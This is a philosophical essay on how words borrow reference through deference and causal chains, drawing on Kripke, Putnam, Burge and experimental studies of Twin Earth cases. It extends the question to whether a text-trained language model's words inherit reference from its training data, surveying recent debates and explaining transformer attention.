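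Some words have no experts to defer to, which is a problem for explaining reference by deference, in models as well as people. Nobody is an expert on tallness, but people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed and killed them all, everyone else could still have used "quotation" to refer to quotation.

The last group refuses to defer. These speakers know who the experts are and understand what deference is, but they think that experts serve an unjust social order and that knowledge should come from something like Wikipedia, with everyone on an equal footing. This refusal is mainly epistemic. A rebel who rejects what doctors say about arthritis may still be content to use the word "arthritis" to mean what they mean, and her protest, like the gardener's disagreement with the botanists, makes more sense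 if she does. Her case would test whether borrowing reference requires deference only if she also rejected the doctors' authority over what her word means. Even then, if she learned "arthritis" in the usual way and has no other disease in mind, it is hard to see what else she could be talking about.

Some philosophers say that speakers who understand a word incompletely must defer to those who understand it completely, rather than to experts. The same counterexamples apply, since a speaker can misidentify these people or refuse to follow them. Cappelen and Deutsch add that Burge gave incomplete understanding "little theoretical weight" and drew no sharp line between knowing a word and knowing about the world.

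Deference isn't sufficient for shared reference either. Suppose Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max decides to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means. When Max says "I own a dog", he has not said that he owns a cat, even if Bob is the world's leading authority on cats and dogs.

### Alfred the anarchist

Communal deference avoids the problem of finding experts, so counterexamples to it must be different. Cappelen and Deutsch describe Alfred, who asks his neighbour why the nights are so noisy. The neighbour explains that they have a newborn, Alpha, who often wakes up. Alfred is an anarchist who has read *Naming and Necessity*. He understands which intention Kripke requires, and he has trained himself not to form it when he hears a new name. He then goes around saying he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much. Cappelen and Deutsch judge that he is referring to Alpha.

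Another of their characters, loosely based on Noam Chomsky, thinks reference is an incoherent idea. He therefore never intends to use a word with the same reference as anyone else. In a second version, he also denies that languages exist, so he doesn't intend to follow his linguistic community either.

This second character is less convincing. A philosopher who denies that beliefs exist presumably still has some, and one who denies that reference exists may still want to talk about the baby his neighbour was talking about. Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, distinguish two readings of Kripke's condition. On the first, the learner must intend to refer to the particular person her source had in mind. On the second, she must intend to use the name as her source did, whoever that picks out. The Chomsky figure rejects the second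 intention in theory, but he may well have the first. Koch and Wiegmann think both readings are too demanding to fit the rest of Kripke's view.

Alfred's case has a different weakness. He hears the baby himself and knows that she lives next door, so he could refer to her without borrowing anyone's reference. A cleaner test would have him overhear the name "Feynman", learn only that its bearer was a physicist, and refuse as usual to adopt other people's reference. Anyone who accepts Kripke's judgement about the person in the street should probably say that Alfred refers to Feynman in this case too, since he has no rival use of the name in mind and his listeners would take him to be talking about Feynman. Thuns observes that hearers normally interpret words without regard to the peculiarities of a speaker's own understanding, and they could also disregard a speaker's peculiar views about deference.

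### Deference as a disposition

The best reply to Alfred is that deference depends on what he does, not on what he believes or announces. On this view, he defers if, for instance, he stops calling the wrong baby "Alpha" when her parents point out his mistake, even if he calls himself a free spirit. Philosophers disagree about whether deferring requires an intention, and some think that speakers mostly defer by default.

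Cappelen and Deutsch answer that nobody has said which behaviour counts. If someone drew up a list, they would tell Alfred about it, and he would refuse to do anything on it and do other things instead. They conjecture that no cluster of behaviour is necessary or sufficient for reference, just as no cluster of beliefs is.

This answer shows at most that Alfred could drop any one behaviour on the list and still refer to Alpha, not that he could drop them all together. If he ignored the parents' corrections, used "Alpha" for whichever baby he liked, and didn't mind whether his remarks had anything to do with the child his neighbour mentioned, it would be far from clear that he was still talking about Alpha. Cappelen and Deutsch let him compensate for what he gives up, but if the compensating behaviour keeps his use in line with everyone else's, a defender of the disposition view can count it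 as deference too.

As Crane's objection to Burge showed, a disposition to defer could only partly determine what a speaker's words refer to. At most it helps to make him a member of whichever community he lives in, and that community's usage then settles the reference.

Cappelen and Deutsch explain membership differently, following Timothy Williamson. Williamson asks what unites many different events into the history of one thing, such as a stone, a society or a word. He thinks the answer is usually that the events are causally related in complex ways, and rarely that they resemble one another. Likewise, the users of a word need not share any belief or attitude. Cappelen and Deutsch do not define the right causal relations and think it would be a mistake to expect a definition. They allow that intentions and attitudes play some role, but think nobody could state that role as a neat condition.

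This is a reasonable attitude towards ordinary speakers, who clearly refer to things, but it helps less with doubtful cases. A parrot that picks up "Alpha" from the same neighbour also has a causal connection to the baby, and someone who denies that the parrot refers to her will want to know what Alfred has that the parrot lacks. Cappelen and Deutsch make a good case that the difference is not an intention to preserve reference, but they do not say what it is.

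### When a name changes its reference

Kripke introduced his condition to handle cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, whose owner does not intend to preserve the name's reference. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that the owner's new intention can explain the change in reference. Deciding to use "Napoleon" for an aardvark may break the link to the emperor, but it does not follow that everyone who makes no such decision needs a positive intention to maintain the link.

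"Madagascar" is harder for Kripke, because Marco Polo seems to have meant to use the name as his informants did. Kripke suggested that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to the mainland. But Cappelen and Deutsch point out that he treated a similar case differently. Someone sees Jones in the distance, takes him for Smith, and says "Smith is smoking a pipe". Kripke held that the name still refers to Smith, even though she wants to talk about the man she sees. If her intention does not change what "Smith" refers to, it is unclear why Marco Polo's intention to talk about the island should change what "Madagascar" refers to. The change may require more speakers to use the name for the island over a longer time. The four cases compare as follows, if one accepts Cappelen and Deutsch's verdict on Alfred.

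| Speaker | Intends to preserve reference? | Keeps the old reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner of "Feynman" | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the aardvark "Napoleon" | No | No |
| Marco Polo, "Madagascar" | Yes | No |
| Alfred, "Alpha" | No | Yes |

Koch and Wiegmann offer a minimal reading of Kripke that accommodates Alfred. On this reading, it is generally enough that a speaker does not intend to use the word differently from the people she heard it from. Alfred meets this condition because he has no other baby in mind, while the aardvark's owner does not meet it. This seems the most plausible form of communal deference, although "deference" is hardly the right word, since a speaker can meet the condition without any attitude towards her community. The reading still gives the wrong result for Marco Polo, who also meets the condition.

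Evans instead concluded from such cases that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, and that Kripke had looked for the causal link in the wrong place. Suppose one person takes another's place without anyone noticing. At first the name still refers to the original person. As people gather information about the newcomer, the name stops referring to anyone, because its users have mixed up two people. It clearly refers to the newcomer only when they have lost all the information that came from the original, and Evans thought this stage is hard to reach in practice.

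Koch and Wiegmann tested the two accounts with variants of Twin Earth in which people from Earth settle on an uninhabited planet where the liquid is XYZ, call it "water", and never intend to change the word's use. Kripke's account implies that the word keeps its reference, whereas Evans's implies that it gradually comes to include XYZ. In one experiment on "water" and another on "salt", each with 200 native English speakers who passed the attention checks, participants judged whether statements about such cases were true or false. Pilot studies had shown that some people call a statement true if the speaker merely believes it, so participants first practised distinguishing truth from belief. The responses indicated that both words switch reference after people have applied them to the new substance for long enough. This counts against the view that intending to preserve a word's reference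 is sufficient to preserve it, at least on Koch and Wiegmann's strict reading of Kripke, who called his account only a picture. The experiments do not show whether the intention is necessary, because everyone in the stories has it.

### What people know about their own words

If speakers borrow reference by deferring, they may not realise how much they do it. *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (Kominsky and Keil, 2014) reports four studies on this. Children and adults both overestimated how much they knew about what words mean, because they underestimated how far they rely on others to settle exactly what a word applies to. The effect was stronger in young children. Adults were explicitly aware that outside knowledge was available. They also judged their own abilities accurately on a different language task, which ruled out general overconfidence as the explanation.

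These results don't fit the theory that speakers consciously defer to others whenever they use a word they only half understand, because someone who thinks she knows the difference between two words has no reason to defer about it. But the results are equally compatible with a disposition to defer, since people who overrate their knowledge may still accept correction, and with no deference at all.

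### What people call water

Other psychologists have asked whether ordinary speakers apply words for natural kinds as Putnam supposed. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked people to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain, including some they call "water" and some they don't. Across four experiments with 159 undergraduates, neither the presence of H₂O nor its estimated proportion accounted well for which liquids had the name, though one might expect the proportion to do so if "water" refers to H₂O whatever it looks like. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, note that Malt's participants thought tea was 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%.

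Braisby, Franks and Hampton argued that such studies had not fully tested Kripke and Putnam's view, which rests on intuitions about how people would use words in several different scenarios. They gave people three types of scenario for various natural kind terms and asked whether statements using those terms were true or false. Tobia and colleagues cite a later paper by the same three researchers as evidence that underlying nature is not people's only criterion.

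Tobia and colleagues then tested Twin Earth itself. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 391 who answered both comprehension questions correctly. Each person read about a substance or animal whose inner nature differed from that of gold, tigers or water. It looked and behaved exactly like the real thing in half of the stories, but not in the other half. Participants then chose one of three answers: that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that there is a sense in which it is but ultimately also a sense in which it is not.

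| | In one sense yes, in another no | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read the standard water story gave Putnam's answer. The third option, that there is a sense in which the thing is a member of the kind and a sense in which it is not, may have attracted people simply because it was offered. So in a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For lookalikes, average agreement was 4.73 with the first half and 4.39 with the second, both only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

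Context also affected people's answers. Of another 456 people, some read that a university must give its students water for a science test, others read that a town bans unapproved pools of water, and the rest got no such background. People were more likely to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's, and the pattern was the same for gold and tigers. Tobia and colleagues found a similar difference with genetically modified salmon, both online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They think the simplest explanation is that people have two sets of criteria, one for appearance and use and another for inner nature, and perhaps that "water" has two related senses.

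Other experiments have produced conflicting results on this. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), also found that appearance and underlying nature both count. But the judgements in their three experiments varied by degree with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones, which suggests a single scale more than two separate senses. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 600 participants answered one of three types of question about lookalike samples. The results did not support two senses, and were consistent with underlying nature being the only criterion. So the findings probably depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

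### What such experiments can settle

Putnam and Kripke relied on judgements they expected their readers to share, and experiments can test whether people do. When most participants reject the standard verdict on Twin Earth, philosophers can no longer present it as what everyone thinks. But calling something water is different from saying what "water" refers to. For example, nobody orders tea by asking for water, whatever they believe is in the cup, and a town that bans unapproved pools has little reason to care about the chemical makeup of the liquid in them.

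Some researchers doubt that the usual methods measure reference. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested the set-up that most experiments on names copy from Kripke's Gödel and Jonah cases, and their results suggest that people's responses never tracked what they were supposed to. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), participants contradicted one another and themselves, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar terms and fantastical stories. They conclude that some terms probably refer by description and others through their causal history, while others are ambiguous or mixed.

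Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, argue that experimenters should test how people use names, not what they think about reference. In one of their methods, participants produce their own sentences. The results counted decisively against classical description theories. Earlier researchers had found that people sometimes use a name for whoever fits the description, but this variation did not appear in seven of Devitt and Porot's eight tests.

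Usage is better evidence because it is part of what gives a word its reference. If English speakers learned all the chemistry and still kept calling XYZ "water", without feeling that they had changed the subject, it would be hard to maintain that their word had only ever applied to H₂O. Externalists can accept this, since they claim that a word's reference depends partly on surroundings, which doesn't require every word to pick out a chemical structure. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, point out that it is far from clear which kinds of variation between speakers would be a serious problem for externalism.

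Judgements about lookalike liquids are even weaker evidence about deference, because a speaker could defer to her community about "water" whether the community uses the word for H₂O, for anything drinkable and clear, or for both. To test communal deference directly, an experimenter would have to describe two speakers who got the same name from the same source, only one of whom intends to preserve its reference, and ask whether what each says about the name's bearer is true.

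## Can a language model's words inherit reference from its training text?

A text-trained model receives strings of symbols but has no contact with the things they describe. The shape and order of symbols do not settle what they refer to, which is a reason to doubt that a model's words refer to anything. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument of this kind, which Koch summarises in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. In their example, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may learn to imitate perfectly how they use the word "coconut", but Bender and Koller hold that it would still not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect utterances of the word to the world. They think the same of a model that knows only how word forms are distributed in text.

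Whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts is a separate question from whether the octopus knows what the word means. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system cannot learn the relation between words and things from form alone, and do not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language. If Putnam is right about elms, a speaker's word can refer to something the speaker cannot pick out, so failing the octopus test does not show that a word lacks reference.

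### Luke, Izzy and the speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people have used a model's inputs to refer to things, so the inputs are more than bare forms. A model trained on Luke's one sentence about Peano gets the name from the same source as Luke, whereas the ants that traced the name in the sand did not get it from anyone.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen say the central question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano. In the published version, they ask instead whether the model's own use traces back to him through the right kind of causal chain, which they think belonging to the speech community would secure. They offer only modest evidence that current models belong, namely that they speak and interact in apparently ordinary ways, and do not claim to have settled the matter.

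Mandelkern and Linzen consider two reasons for excluding models from the linguistic community. The first is that members may need to be able to draw certain inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", much as Putnam required speakers to know a stereotype. This is unlikely to be a problem, since connections between words are what a model learns best. The second is that speakers may need certain intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong version of this requirement, on which a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Luke's beliefs about Peano fit Gödel, so his "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. A weaker version, which they take more seriously, requires the speaker to implicitly intend to use the word in keeping with its history in the community. Small children meet this condition without being able to say anything about communities or reference. They leave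 open whether models meet it, though they mention that Ostertag has argued against it, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano.

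If that is right, isolation from the world does not prevent reference, and the octopus may be able to talk about coconuts. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, and he may well intend to use words as his correspondents do. Someone who thinks that models have no intentions can accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer.

### Training in place of an intention

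Koch, who ran the experiments on "water" and "salt" with Wiegmann, tries to explain what a model's words refer to without appealing to intentions. He assumes that current models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that people do. He leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words.

Koch asks whether Kripke's condition requires a matching intention or only the absence of a conflicting one, and whether it applies when a speaker learns a name or each time she uses it. He thinks that once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that she does not intend to depart from what others mean, because people use familiar names more or less automatically. Learning a name requires more, because something has to connect the learner's future use with other people's past use. A person can make this connection by intending to use the name as others do, whoever it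 refers to.

| | Learning the name | Later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Intends to use it as others do | Has no conflicting intention |
| Model, according to Koch | Training makes its use follow that of the text | Has no conflicting intention |

Koch argues that training connects a model's words to existing usage, because a model that learns to predict the next token learns to use words as its training text does. On his view, a system that carries on existing usage will not give Napoleon's name to an aardvark, so it needs no intention to rule out such cases. Koch admits that this is a contingent fact about current models, since engineers could train a system to depart from human usage.

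Green replies, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, that Koch has overlooked the possibility that speakers need a matching intention every time, but an implicit one, like the intentions that guide walking. Suppose someone has mentioned Barack Obama several times and then says that she had no intention of referring to anyone. Green thinks we would become less confident that she had been talking about Obama, even though she had no conflicting intention. This is some evidence for Green's proposal, but we might equally doubt that she has described her intentions correctly, as with Alfred the anarchist.

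Green also disputes Koch's statement that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A model represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers, based on how they are distributed in text, and it cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch also does not credit models with the sophistication needed to apologise or give a warning, though some of the training texts are apologies and warnings. These differences are real, but Koch's argument requires only that the words keep the same reference. Luke can likewise use "Peano" to refer to Peano, though he cannot do most of what a historian of logic does with the name.

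Green prefers a different argument that a model's words have their usual meanings. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar, which a person can do without understanding them. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing any Swahili, as long as he is sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb. He has then uttered a sentence meaning that the dog barks, whereas dust that settled in the same shape would contain no words. Since models are highly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their outputs are words with their standard meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, which covers only names and terms for kinds, Green's covers all words.

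But sensitivity to grammar cannot explain why the Swahili sentence is about dogs. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model could learn the language's grammar and continue its texts convincingly, but its outputs would still mean nothing. Green's sentence is about dogs because he got the words, directly or indirectly, from people who use them to talk about dogs. His argument therefore also depends on a connection to earlier speakers.

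### From the photocopier to the language model

None of this explains how a sentence nobody has written before could inherit a meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald build up an explanation from simpler machines. They are defending the view that models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They are not convinced that this view is correct, mainly because models can coin names for new things, but they think it can account for new sentences.

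Lederman and Mahowald start with copies of a text. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name in her manuscript refers to the poet. They call this basic reference, because an agent produced the word directly. The name on a page of a later printing also refers to him, but derivatively, because of its causal connection to the manuscript. Nobody has to supervise the connection. If the page blew into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident, the name on the copies would still refer to Shakespeare.

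The next machines are n-gram models, which choose each word using only the previous n − 1 words and the frequencies with which different words follow them in the training text. With a very large n, such as 1,000, the model reproduces stretches of its training text, so it works like the photocopier. With n = 1, it ignores the preceding words. Lederman and Mahowald suggest thinking of this single-word model as repeatedly picking a word at random from the training text and copying it. Each "Shakespeare" it copies still refers to the poet. Almost everything it produces is gibberish, but very occasionally it produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that this sentence as a whole has no meaning, although its individual words do, because the words came together by accident. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

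So a sentence needs something that binds its words together, and Lederman and Mahowald use another simple machine to show what this could be. It takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with a name drawn at random from its training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it seems to mean something. The name comes from one source and the structure from another, and the machine reliably carries the structure over. They call this causal sensitivity to the structure, and offer a rough test of whether a model is causally sensitive to a property P:

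- If the training text had P, would the model reliably produce outputs that have P?
- If the training text lacked P, would the model reliably produce outputs that lack P?

For modern models, P cannot just be grammaticality, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it in line with the conventions of English. Modern models appear to pass the test, since nearly everything they produce is intelligible, and they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. Errors of fact do not count against them, because a false sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

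The words of a bigram model, which chooses each word using only the one before it, do not inherit reference from its training text. The model can produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote", but nothing connects "plays" to "Shakespeare" except the word between them. Lederman and Mahowald reach the following verdicts.

| Machine | Do its words inherit reference? | Do its sentences inherit meaning? |
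|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Yes | Yes |
| n-gram model with very large n | Yes | Yes |
| Single-word model | Yes | No |
| Two-word model | Yes | Perhaps short phrases, probably not longer sentences |
| Name-swapping machine | Yes | Yes |
| Modern language model | Yes | Yes |

The least secure step is the one from copying to predicting. Every occurrence of "Shakespeare" in the training text slightly adjusts a modern model's parameters, so the model's use of the name comes from all of them together rather than from any particular page. Lederman and Mahowald would reply that the low-level mechanism doesn't matter. A photocopier responds to ink marks rather than words, but it reliably produces words when given words. They also say that a model trained on single letters could produce meaningful words if it were reliable enough at producing real ones. This reply seems fair when everyone who used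 the name was talking about the same person, but it is less clear what a word inherits when people used it for different things.

Pepp (2025) appears to hold a similar view. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* cites her together with Lederman and Mahowald for the idea that outputs could have a derived meaning, like a photocopy's, without the model intending to communicate anything. This would be compatible with the possibility Pepp left open in her earlier paper, that what a name refers to depends on what its user has in mind, because the people who wrote the training text had someone in mind.

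### Joining a practice without meaning to

Grindrod asks whether a model without mental states could use words meaningfully in its own right, rather than producing text that has meaning only as a copy does. Some philosophers draw on theories of what gives thoughts their content and ask whether training gives a model's states a function directed at the world. Grindrod doubts that training a model to predict words does this, and he turns to theories of what gives words their meaning. He argues that even if people needed intentions to set up a linguistic convention, it does not follow that everyone who later uses the convention needs them too.

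Grindrod suggests that, on Evans's account of names, a model is a consumer. It has stored the information that people associate with a name, and it shows this by answering questions about the bearer and rephrasing the answers. Language models trained only to predict text have also done well at recognising that, for example, "Barbara" in a sentence names a person and "UK" a place. But a model has no dealings with the bearers of names, so it can never be a producer. Grindrod thinks this preserves what is right in the sceptic's position, because models depend on people to maintain the link between a name and its bearer.

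This account modifies that of Evans, who held that a speaker must manifest an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Evans thought this necessary mainly because several people can share a name, and something has to determine which of them the speaker means. Grindrod drops the requirement and suggests that context could determine this instead, perhaps including what comes later in the conversation. This will not persuade anyone who thinks Evans was right to require the intention.

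Ruth Millikan's theory explains a word's meaning by its history. People keep reproducing a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and a new instance of the word has its meaning because it belongs to this lineage, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant's trail that happens to look like a word belongs to no such lineage. Grindrod argues that a modern model's outputs do belong to one, because training picks up the factors that led people to use a word where they did, and these factors then help to explain why the model produces it. The analysis done by a model that looks only at pairs of words is too shallow for this. Grindrod admits that the explanation works differently in people, who don't choose their words by analysing an enormous record of past usage.

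### The case for implicit intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye accept that facts outside a speaker's head help determine reference, but they deny that a word can have a meaning without an intention. They argue from ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though every listener had good reason to interpret it differently.

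They think the point applies to all words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to indefinitely many languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. They think the speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply, within the limits of what she can expect her audience to understand.

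The intentions they have in mind don't require a speaker to reflect on conventions or be able to state them. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the first concept causing her to say "bat". Likewise, someone who learns the name "Peano" from a web page acquires a concept of Peano, which explains her later uses of the name. If she then gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a second concept.

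Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe one case that fits their argument less well. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which kind of bat the person meant, and later reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". They accept that the original speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, and that she may not know what that is. They say such cases are rare. This may be true of people, but a text-trained model would always be in something like Sita's position, so the case can't be set aside as rare. They could reply that Sita still defers, and that deferring requires an intention. That reply relies on Kripke's condition, and the cases of Alfred and the aardvark's owner suggest that the condition may exclude only speakers who decide to depart from existing use.

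### Tokens, vectors and "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models cannot have even implicit intentions, given how they process text. One reason they give is that information about meaning is lost before processing begins. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens based on how often strings of characters occur, not on what they mean. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example of "motionlessness", which GPT-4's tokeniser splits into "motion" and "lessness".

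The information may survive the splitting, because a model receives the tokens in order and can learn which combinations work as units. People likewise read words made of letters that mean nothing by themselves. Grindrod cites a study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick of BERT, a language model developed at Google. They found that its internal states carry information about parts of speech, how words group into phrases, and which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The raw text that BERT learned from marks none of this explicitly.

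A more specific claim is that the word "bat" receives the same vector whether it stands for a mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model's internal states cannot settle which of the two its output is about. But this is true only of the first step. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token. It then passes the vectors through many layers, and each layer changes every vector depending on the other words in the text. Grindrod explains the main operation, called attention. For each word, the layer calculates a score for every word in the context and adds up their vectors, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If xᵢ is the current vector for word i, then, leaving out some details, attention calculates

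xᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(Q xᵢ · K xⱼ).

Q, K and V are sets of numbers that the model learns in training, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each word i. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but it ends up with a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans, because different neighbouring words contribute to it. Mandelkern and Linzen report a 2019 study by Coenen and colleagues, which found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses.

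So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong about which internal states matter here, because the later vectors determine the output. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They say there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means in this answer. But "mammals" and "fly" have already influenced the model's states by the time it produces "bat", and those states would have been different in a conversation about cricket.

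Context will not always settle which sense a word has. BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas a chatbot produces its answer from left to right. If a chatbot began a text with "A bat" and had no earlier text to draw on, its states might not favour either sense. Green accepts that there will sometimes be no fact about whether a model's "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He does not count this against his view, since people sometimes speak ambiguously without realising it.

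The correction also weakens the argument about intentions. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention consists in an internal representation causing a person's words. A model has different kinds of state for the animal and sporting senses of "bat", and these states influence what it writes, which seems to meet at least part of that requirement. They can still reply that neither state represents bats and that both only track how people use the word "bat". But ambiguity no longer supports their conclusion, which now depends on their general claim that a system trained to predict tokens can have beliefs only about tokens. They support this claim by noting that transformers can process amino acid sequences or a fish's brain activity as readily as text, and that nothing in the vectors indicates which of these they encode. An externalist would expect this, because on her view the vectors'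 history settles what they encode, whether or not anything in the vectors indicates it.

They also point out that models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. This is a reason to doubt that it has a settled belief about, say, who proved incompleteness, but not much reason to doubt that the answers are about Peano, since two answers can contradict each other about Peano only if both are about him.

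### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, because copying preserves Carson's text. They think a language model does not preserve its training text in this way. They argue that its outputs seem meaningful only because readers pretend that a competent speaker of English produced them. They call this ersatz meaning, and say it can still help people learn.

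Critics present Lederman and Mahowald with a dilemma about what understanding a sentence requires. If a reader only has to find an interpretation that fits the conventions of some possible language, then almost anything is intelligible, and a model's outputs have only ersatz meaning. If the reader and the producer must share an interpretation, then nobody can understand a model's outputs, because the model has no interpretation. But Lederman and Mahowald already accept that a sentence formed by the wind can be intelligible and still mean nothing. In their view, intelligibility helps to combine words that have inherited their reference from earlier uses, and the wind's words have inherited none. The second option assumes that a sentence has a meaning only if its producer has an interpretation of it, which Lederman and Mahowald deny.

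Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting objection is about English*, an imaginary language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, and their text had the same statistical properties as the real text, the model would have the same parameters and give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

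The English* example does not quite work as an application of Lederman and Mahowald's test. It changes what the training text means but leaves it intelligible, because people could still understand the same strings by the conventions of English, and speakers of English* could understand them by their own. Still, the example shows that the meaning of the training text affects how a model works only by shaping the patterns of words in that text. But the same is true of a photocopier, which would print the same marks from a page of English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep their meaning.

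The same is true of people who borrow words. If Putnam's community swapped the meanings of "elm" and "beech", his own state would not change, and the same goes for Burge's patient and "arthritis". English* applies this kind of thought experiment to a whole language. If a word could refer only when a change in its meaning would have changed the speaker, Putnam's "elm" would not refer to elms. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Putnam, unlike a model, intends to defer to his community. That may be so, but then the argument depends on the model's lack of that intention, and English* adds nothing to it.

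People and text-trained models still differ in how many of their words depend entirely on other speakers. A child growing up among speakers of English* might see them point to cats when they said "dog", and much of what she learned would therefore differ from what an English-speaking child learns. Only words she knew purely from other people, as Putnam knew "elm", could work in exactly the same way in both communities. Every word in a text-trained model is like this. Izzy is the only human example that comes close, since his screen could show him the same strings in either world. Anyone who thinks he refers to Peano has a reason to think a speaker can borrow nearly an entire vocabulary.

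A defender of inherited reference should therefore accept that the source of the training text, and nothing inside the model, makes the model's words English. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and they think it obvious that even great fluency would have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the model's words would have no reference to inherit, even if it wrote the same sentences as a model trained on Wikipedia.

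### Where "I" and "here" differ from "Peano"

Baggio and Murphy reject externalism in general. They hold that people, not words, refer, and that people need certain cognitive systems to do so. But they also want to be able to call a model's false statements false. They suggest that a model's summary of research on electrons could be about electrons, and so could be checked for accuracy, even though neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. They may be conceding more than they intend, because it is hard to see how facts about electrons could make a sentence false if no part of it stood for electrons.

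Baggio and Murphy's more effective criticism is about scope. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", but the question in their title is about words in general. Baggio and Murphy ask what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" could trace back to. Koch has a partial answer. He argues that words such as "money" and "woman" work like "gold", because they apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples, and that speakers can pass them on in the same way. "Democracy" might belong with these if it picks out a real type of government, though samples that everyone accepts are harder to find.

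Inheritance is harder to apply to "I", "here" and "now" than to names. "Peano", used as the mathematician's name, refers to the same man each time, so a speaker can inherit its reference from an earlier use. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. If a model's "here" inherited its reference from a travel diary in the training text, it would refer to wherever the diarist was when writing. A photocopy of the diary preserves that reference, but a model that combines what it has learned from millions of writers does not preserve any one writer's location.

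A model could inherit the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "here" to the speaker's location, but the rule supplies a referent only if there is a speaker. Baggio and Murphy argue that neither a model nor the character it plays in a conversation occupies the kind of space that "I" and "here" require. "Now" is perhaps easier, since a model produces each answer at a particular time.

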